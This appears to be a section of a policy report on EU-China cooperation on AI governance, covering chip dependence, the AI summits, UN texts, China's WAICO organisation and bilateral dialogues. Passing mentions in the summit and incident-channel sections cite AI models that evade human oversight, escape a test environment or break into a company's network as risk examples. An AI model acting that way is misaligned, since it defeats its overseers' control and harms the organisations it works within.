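Any agreement with Beijing also depends on Europe's relationship with Washington. According to Abram, Europe relies on the United States for hardware, software and AI models, and on China for certain parts of the supply chain.

Europe has few leading AI models of its own, and Wang Kai quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall as calling Chinese open-weight models "an important alternative" to reliance on American technology. Nobody can switch off a model that a European company has already downloaded. But the company still needs chips to run it, and the most widely used ones come from the American company Nvidia. It also depends on the Chinese developer for the next version, and inherits any weak safeguards or refusals to discuss political topics. Using Chinese models on American chips would not make Europe independent, but it would spread its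 dependence across two countries, which may be safer than relying on one.

The United States has shown that it can use its position to restrict Europe's trade in chips and chipmaking machines. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have limited imports of advanced AI chips by seventeen EU countries, including Poland, while exempting the other ten. A new administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. American pressure also contributed to Dutch restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking machines to China, although the Dutch government justified them with its own security interests.

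The clearest constraint is in the EU-US joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025. In it, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones to "avoid technology leakage to destinations of concern". The statement is not a binding treaty and does not name China, but China is the obvious example. If the AI Office gave a Chinese laboratory access to a model's inner workings, or to methods for making models more capable, Washington could argue that the EU had broken its word. Washington would have much less reason to object to a common label size or a test for watermarks.

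Abram thinks Europe has some power because foreign companies want access to its large market and often have to accept its rules to get it. But he warns officials in Brussels not to assume that the rest of the world will automatically follow the AI Act. He attributes the decision to delay parts of it partly to worries about competitiveness and dependence. His explanation is compatible with the Digital Omnibus, which gives late standards as one of the reasons for the delay (European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026)).

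European officials are also looking for an agreement that would include the United States. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Standards bodies already offer a place to work on technical questions, and Abram notes that they are among the last international forums where the United States is still active. If European and Chinese engineers proposed a common test in SC 42, American delegates could help write it, and Washington would find it harder to treat the result as a European concession to China.

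## Declarations and dialogues: what the EU and China have signed

Since 2023 the EU and China have both signed three summit declarations on AI, and EU member states have joined China in backing several United Nations texts. But by early December 2026 the EU and China had published no bilateral text on AI. None of the shared documents is a treaty, so neither side has a legal claim if the other ignores them.

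### Four AI summits

The British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

| Summit text | China | EU | United States | What the signatories wrote about testing or labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers must look after safety, "including through systems for safety testing" |
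| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Governments will work on common thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | They will "continue the work on AI transparency" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | They support voluntary measures and shared tools for trustworthy AI |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that developers of the most powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. This makes testing primarily the companies' job. The governments promised mainly to identify shared risks and develop their own policies. They named deceptive AI content as a risk but did not promise to label it.

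On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models before release. The group included the EU and the United States but not China. Joint testing is still divided this way, since the international network of AI safety institutes includes the EU but no Chinese body.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that gave examples of severe risks, such as a model that helps someone obtain chemical weapons or that evades human oversight. China sent representatives but did not sign the statement. The Chinese company Zhipu joined 15 other companies, including OpenAI and Mistral, in voluntary commitments to test their models for severe risks and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. These commitments, made by companies rather than governments, are more specific about testing and labelling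 than any other summit text with both Chinese and European signatures.

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised heavy regulation and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government found the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The United States later joined the New Delhi declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations endorsed. The number of signatories tripled between the first summit and the fourth, and the language on safety became weaker.

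### UN texts on labels, and a panel without powers

The EU and China come closest to a common position on labelling in two UN texts from 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI without a vote. The United States drafted it, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution encourages tools that show where content came from, "such as watermarking or labelling". In September's Global Digital Compact, governments called on technology companies to use labels, watermarks and other methods against harmful AI content.

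The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, but its 27 member states do. Neither text specifies a format, a deadline or who must add the label, so the Chinese Measures and the AI Act are consistent with both.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence but cannot prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, China, France and Germany voted in favour, and the United States voted against.

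The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities.

China and the EU emphasise different items on that list. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads a Shanghai research institute, told the meeting that developing countries lacked the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and write standards. He said China was working through the UN to help them, Xinhua reported. Panel members are supposed to be independent, but the Chinese government usually makes the same argument.

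The European Commission promised in 2023 to contribute to the UN discussions, and in talks with Beijing that year it called for AI use "in full respect of universal human rights". UN texts mention development as well as rights, so they can accommodate both the EU's and China's positions. They do not settle what happens when a government says that a right must give way to stability.

The next session is due in New York in May 2027. It will give European and Chinese officials another place to talk, but the Dialogue cannot adopt mandatory tests or labels.

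### What China has proposed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China proposed tests graded by risk, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and a new international institution under the UN. The graded tests would fit the EU's AI Act.

The initiative also asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty, and opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. European governments object to covert foreign influence campaigns too, but Beijing also treats foreign criticism of its human rights record as interference. The two sides could therefore accept the same wording and still disagree, in nearly every case, about whether it applies.

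In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a more detailed plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include risk testing, exchanging information on threats, making AI services traceable, and writing standards through ISO, IEC and the ITU. The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act took part in a forum at the conference, according to SESEC's *CEN-CENELEC JTC21 Involved in 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC)*. Exchanging threat information and working through existing standards bodies are the parts closest to what the EU already does with other partners. Traceability is more difficult because it raises the same problem as the Chinese records that can link a file to a user.

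China presents these proposals as an alternative to groups of rich countries. A position paper it took to the UN in July 2026 centres on "digital sovereignty", including each country's right to choose its own technological path, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The EU also wants technological sovereignty, mainly in the sense of depending less on foreign suppliers. Beijing's version also protects a government's control over what its citizens can read.

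### The Shanghai organisation

In July 2025, Li Qiang also proposed creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba, Belarus and Serbia, a candidate for EU membership.

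ChinaTechNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the number of signatories had risen to 38 by August. A later European report gives 28, perhaps because it counts only the founders other than China. No EU country has joined.

Under the agreement, WAICO should promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". This wording is too general to show whether WAICO will test models or write labelling standards. Its first concrete offers are for training. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

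The same article, citing Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system. Beijing stresses that the organisation will uphold the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions are accurate, because WAICO is legally separate from the UN but its founders promise to respect the Charter.

Accounts differ on whether China has invited the EU to join. In October the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo, in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), cited the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, whose sources said Beijing had proposed membership to the Commission. The Commission had reportedly told national experts about the proposal that week. But on 23 October the Commission said it had received no formal invitation, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). An informal approach would explain both reports. China's foreign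 minister, Wang Yi, had already welcomed "all parties" in June, according to Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026).

The EU has meanwhile joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. The Commission signed the group's declaration in June 2026. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the Commission says the declaration is not legally binding. It also quotes a Fudan University professor who warns that Europe will become more dependent on American technology. This position is predictable for a Chinese state newspaper, but Tao also cites French criticism of Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported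 more opposition.

For now, a country can join both groups. In June the American official in charge of Pax Silica said that Kazakhstan would join, and in July Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO. Washington may not tolerate this for long. In August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both.

If the EU joined WAICO, it would be entering an organisation that China designed and that no EU member state helped found. If it stays out, it will have less influence on what Brazil or Indonesia learns there about testing and standards. It could still work with those countries through the UN and ISO, where it already has allies.

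### Talks between Brussels and Beijing

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | First high-level digital dialogue | Discussion only |
| September 2023 | Second high-level digital dialogue | Exchange of views |
| December 2023 | EU-China summit | No joint statement |
| July 2025 | EU-China summit | A joint text on climate, none on AI |
| June 2026 | Meeting of trade ministers | Four working groups, none on AI |
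| September 2026 | Round table of the economic and social councils | Speeches |

The 2023 digital dialogue in Beijing came closest to addressing AI governance. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led the talks. The Commission explained the draft AI Act, and China described its digital policies. The two sides also agreed to resume a technical dialogue on information technology, which began in 2009 and last took place in 2020.

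The Commission and China's customs administration did sign an action plan that day on unsafe products sold online. They agreed to exchange information about such products quickly, hold regular workshops and train companies in EU safety rules. The plan lists the responsible authorities and their tasks, which no EU-China text does for AI.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued statement following the 24th EU-China Summit* gives a more promising account of the December 2023 summit, reporting that both sides accepted that voluntary safeguards were useful but binding rules were ultimately necessary. This is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment, because the summit produced no joint statement. A signed agreement would have been significant, but it would have changed little because China already had binding rules and EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act that same week.

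In August 2024, the Commission and the CAC began narrower talks on the problems European companies face in sending non-personal data out of China. The talks do not cover AI safety, but they show that the Commission can deal with the CAC directly.

In June 2026 the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, agreed to hold regular consultations on trade and investment. Ng (2026), in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, calls their text the first joint statement since 2019, although the two sides also issued one on climate in 2025. The working groups deal with the trade balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat, expects the talks on export controls to include AI technology. Those talks would concern who may buy the technology,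 and the officials would have little reason to discuss how to test it.

The September round table in Hangzhou dealt with AI more directly. It brought together the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, and its Chinese counterpart. The Chinese state portal China.org.cn reported in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026) that speakers from both sides wanted closer cooperation. Vasco De Mello, from the European employers' group, said no country could manage the risks alone. Miao Wei, from a Chinese political advisory body, called for more safety research and joint action against cross-border crime involving AI. Luka Bogdan, from the European civil society group, warned that the consequences of losing control of AI would be very hard to manage.

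The speeches suggest that both sides can discuss loss of control without embarrassment. But the two councils only advise, and the Chinese report mentions no joint commitment. Official contacts continue on other subjects. At the economic and financial dialogue in Beijing on 23 November, the two sides discussed economic policy and G20 cooperation, according to People's Daily Online's *China, EU hold 17th economic, financial dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

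### What France and Germany signed

France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance on 6 May 2024, during Xi Jinping's visit to Paris. The EU and China have not issued one. France and China committed themselves to safe and trustworthy AI and recognised the UN's central role. They also agreed that rules should be flexible enough for a fast-moving technology while protecting personal data, users, and authors whose works AI companies use.

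China attended the Paris summit in February 2025 and signed its statement. This was a diplomatic success for France, which wanted countries outside the West to take part. But the two governments did not agree on a common test, label or way to report incidents.

Germany's agreements are narrower. In April 2024 its transport ministry signed a declaration with China's industry ministry on automated and connected driving. In June it agreed with the CAC to hold regular talks about data transfers, which are a practical problem for German carmakers that collect data from vehicles in China.

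Member states can sign such texts, but they cannot use them to change the AI Act or to promise access to models that the AI Office supervises. If France wanted to recognise a Chinese safety test for a general-purpose model, it would have to persuade the rest of the EU.

### Why the talks have stayed general

No single official on either side has the authority to agree to everything. The Commission needs authorisation from the member states' governments to negotiate a treaty, and even a non-binding text can require their approval. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding agreement with Switzerland because the governments had not approved it. An administrative arrangement like the one with Singapore is simpler, but it can cover only what the participating authorities are already allowed to do. National security remains the responsibility of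 the member states.

In China, the foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement, the commerce ministry runs the trade talks, and the CAC issues the labelling rules. A vice-premier can speak for all of them, as Zhang did in 2023. But the two sides have held the high-level digital dialogue only twice, three years apart, which is too rarely to work out details.

The EU also prefers partners whose legal systems and security interests are closer to its own. After the 2023 dialogue, a commissioner said the EU and China had "distinct approaches and systems" for AI and data. The Commission named the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, as one of its main forums for AI governance. A practical reason for this preference is that governments that exchange unpublished test results must trust each other to keep them secret.

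Chinese commentators see such groups as exclusive. In an invited article for China Daily, a professor at Tongji University accused the United States of using a small circle of countries to turn AI into a tool of unilateral governance. The professor proposed a high-level EU-China dialogue on AI governance, a joint task force, and a centre that would test models for security flaws and warn of misuse. The article also acknowledged European worries about privacy, national security and the values built into Chinese models. Its appearance in a state newspaper suggests that Beijing does not mind the idea, though it is not an official offer.

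Some Europeans want closer cooperation too. Jens Eskelund, who represents European companies in China, argues in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) that two separate sets of standards would raise costs. He welcomes both sides' work in ISO and IEC but adds that "activity is not the same as alignment". His members have a commercial interest in common rules, and Beijing Review, a state magazine, has an interest in printing his call for them, but these interests don't make his argument about costs wrong.

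Trade disputes take up much of the attention that might otherwise go to AI. Ng reports that China's trade surplus with the EU reached €360.6 billion in 2025, 15% more than the year before. Two days before the June meeting, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that China could handle even a freeze in economic relations. At the meeting, Wang Wentao objected to the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act. An EU official who offered China a joint safety test that week would have had to explain why the EU also wanted to keep some Chinese suppliers out of its critical infrastructure. The two policies are awkward to present together, though they are compatible because the EU can study a product's faults without buying it.

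Europeans also disagree about what they want from AI regulation. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI only on 13 November 2026, in Dublin. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), they focused on investment and competitiveness, and Macron called for faster decisions and more computing power for European companies. European Council President António Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the leaders would discuss AI again in February 2027. While member states argue over how much of the AI Act to delay or simplify, the Commission will find it hard to offer Beijing a commitment based on it.

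### The American channel to Beijing

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident, so the term could cover a model that escapes from a test environment, a cyberattack, or a fake video of a president.

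The first US-China talks under that arrangement had taken place shortly before, as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, a more specific agreement than any the EU and China have reached on AI.

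The new channel makes it easier for the EU to talk to China. US officials can hardly accuse the EU of departing from the US approach if European officials ask Beijing for the same kind of incident warnings. The EU could also wait to see which incidents the United States and China report, then propose a similar reporting form instead of designing its own.

It could also leave Europe with less to offer. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so their governments may settle the important questions between themselves and inform the EU later, if at all. The EU has already had to learn about one serious incident from an OpenAI blog post. Its main advantage is the AI Act, which requires developers that sell in Europe to report to the AI Office, regardless of what the US and China decide.

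The American arrangement is also fragile, because the AI talks began within trade negotiations and a new tariff dispute could interrupt them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The EU could not copy this military work, because its member states control their own armed forces and the AI Act excludes military systems. A European channel would have to concentrate on civilian failures, such as a chatbot that leaks medical records or an AI agent that breaks into a company's network.
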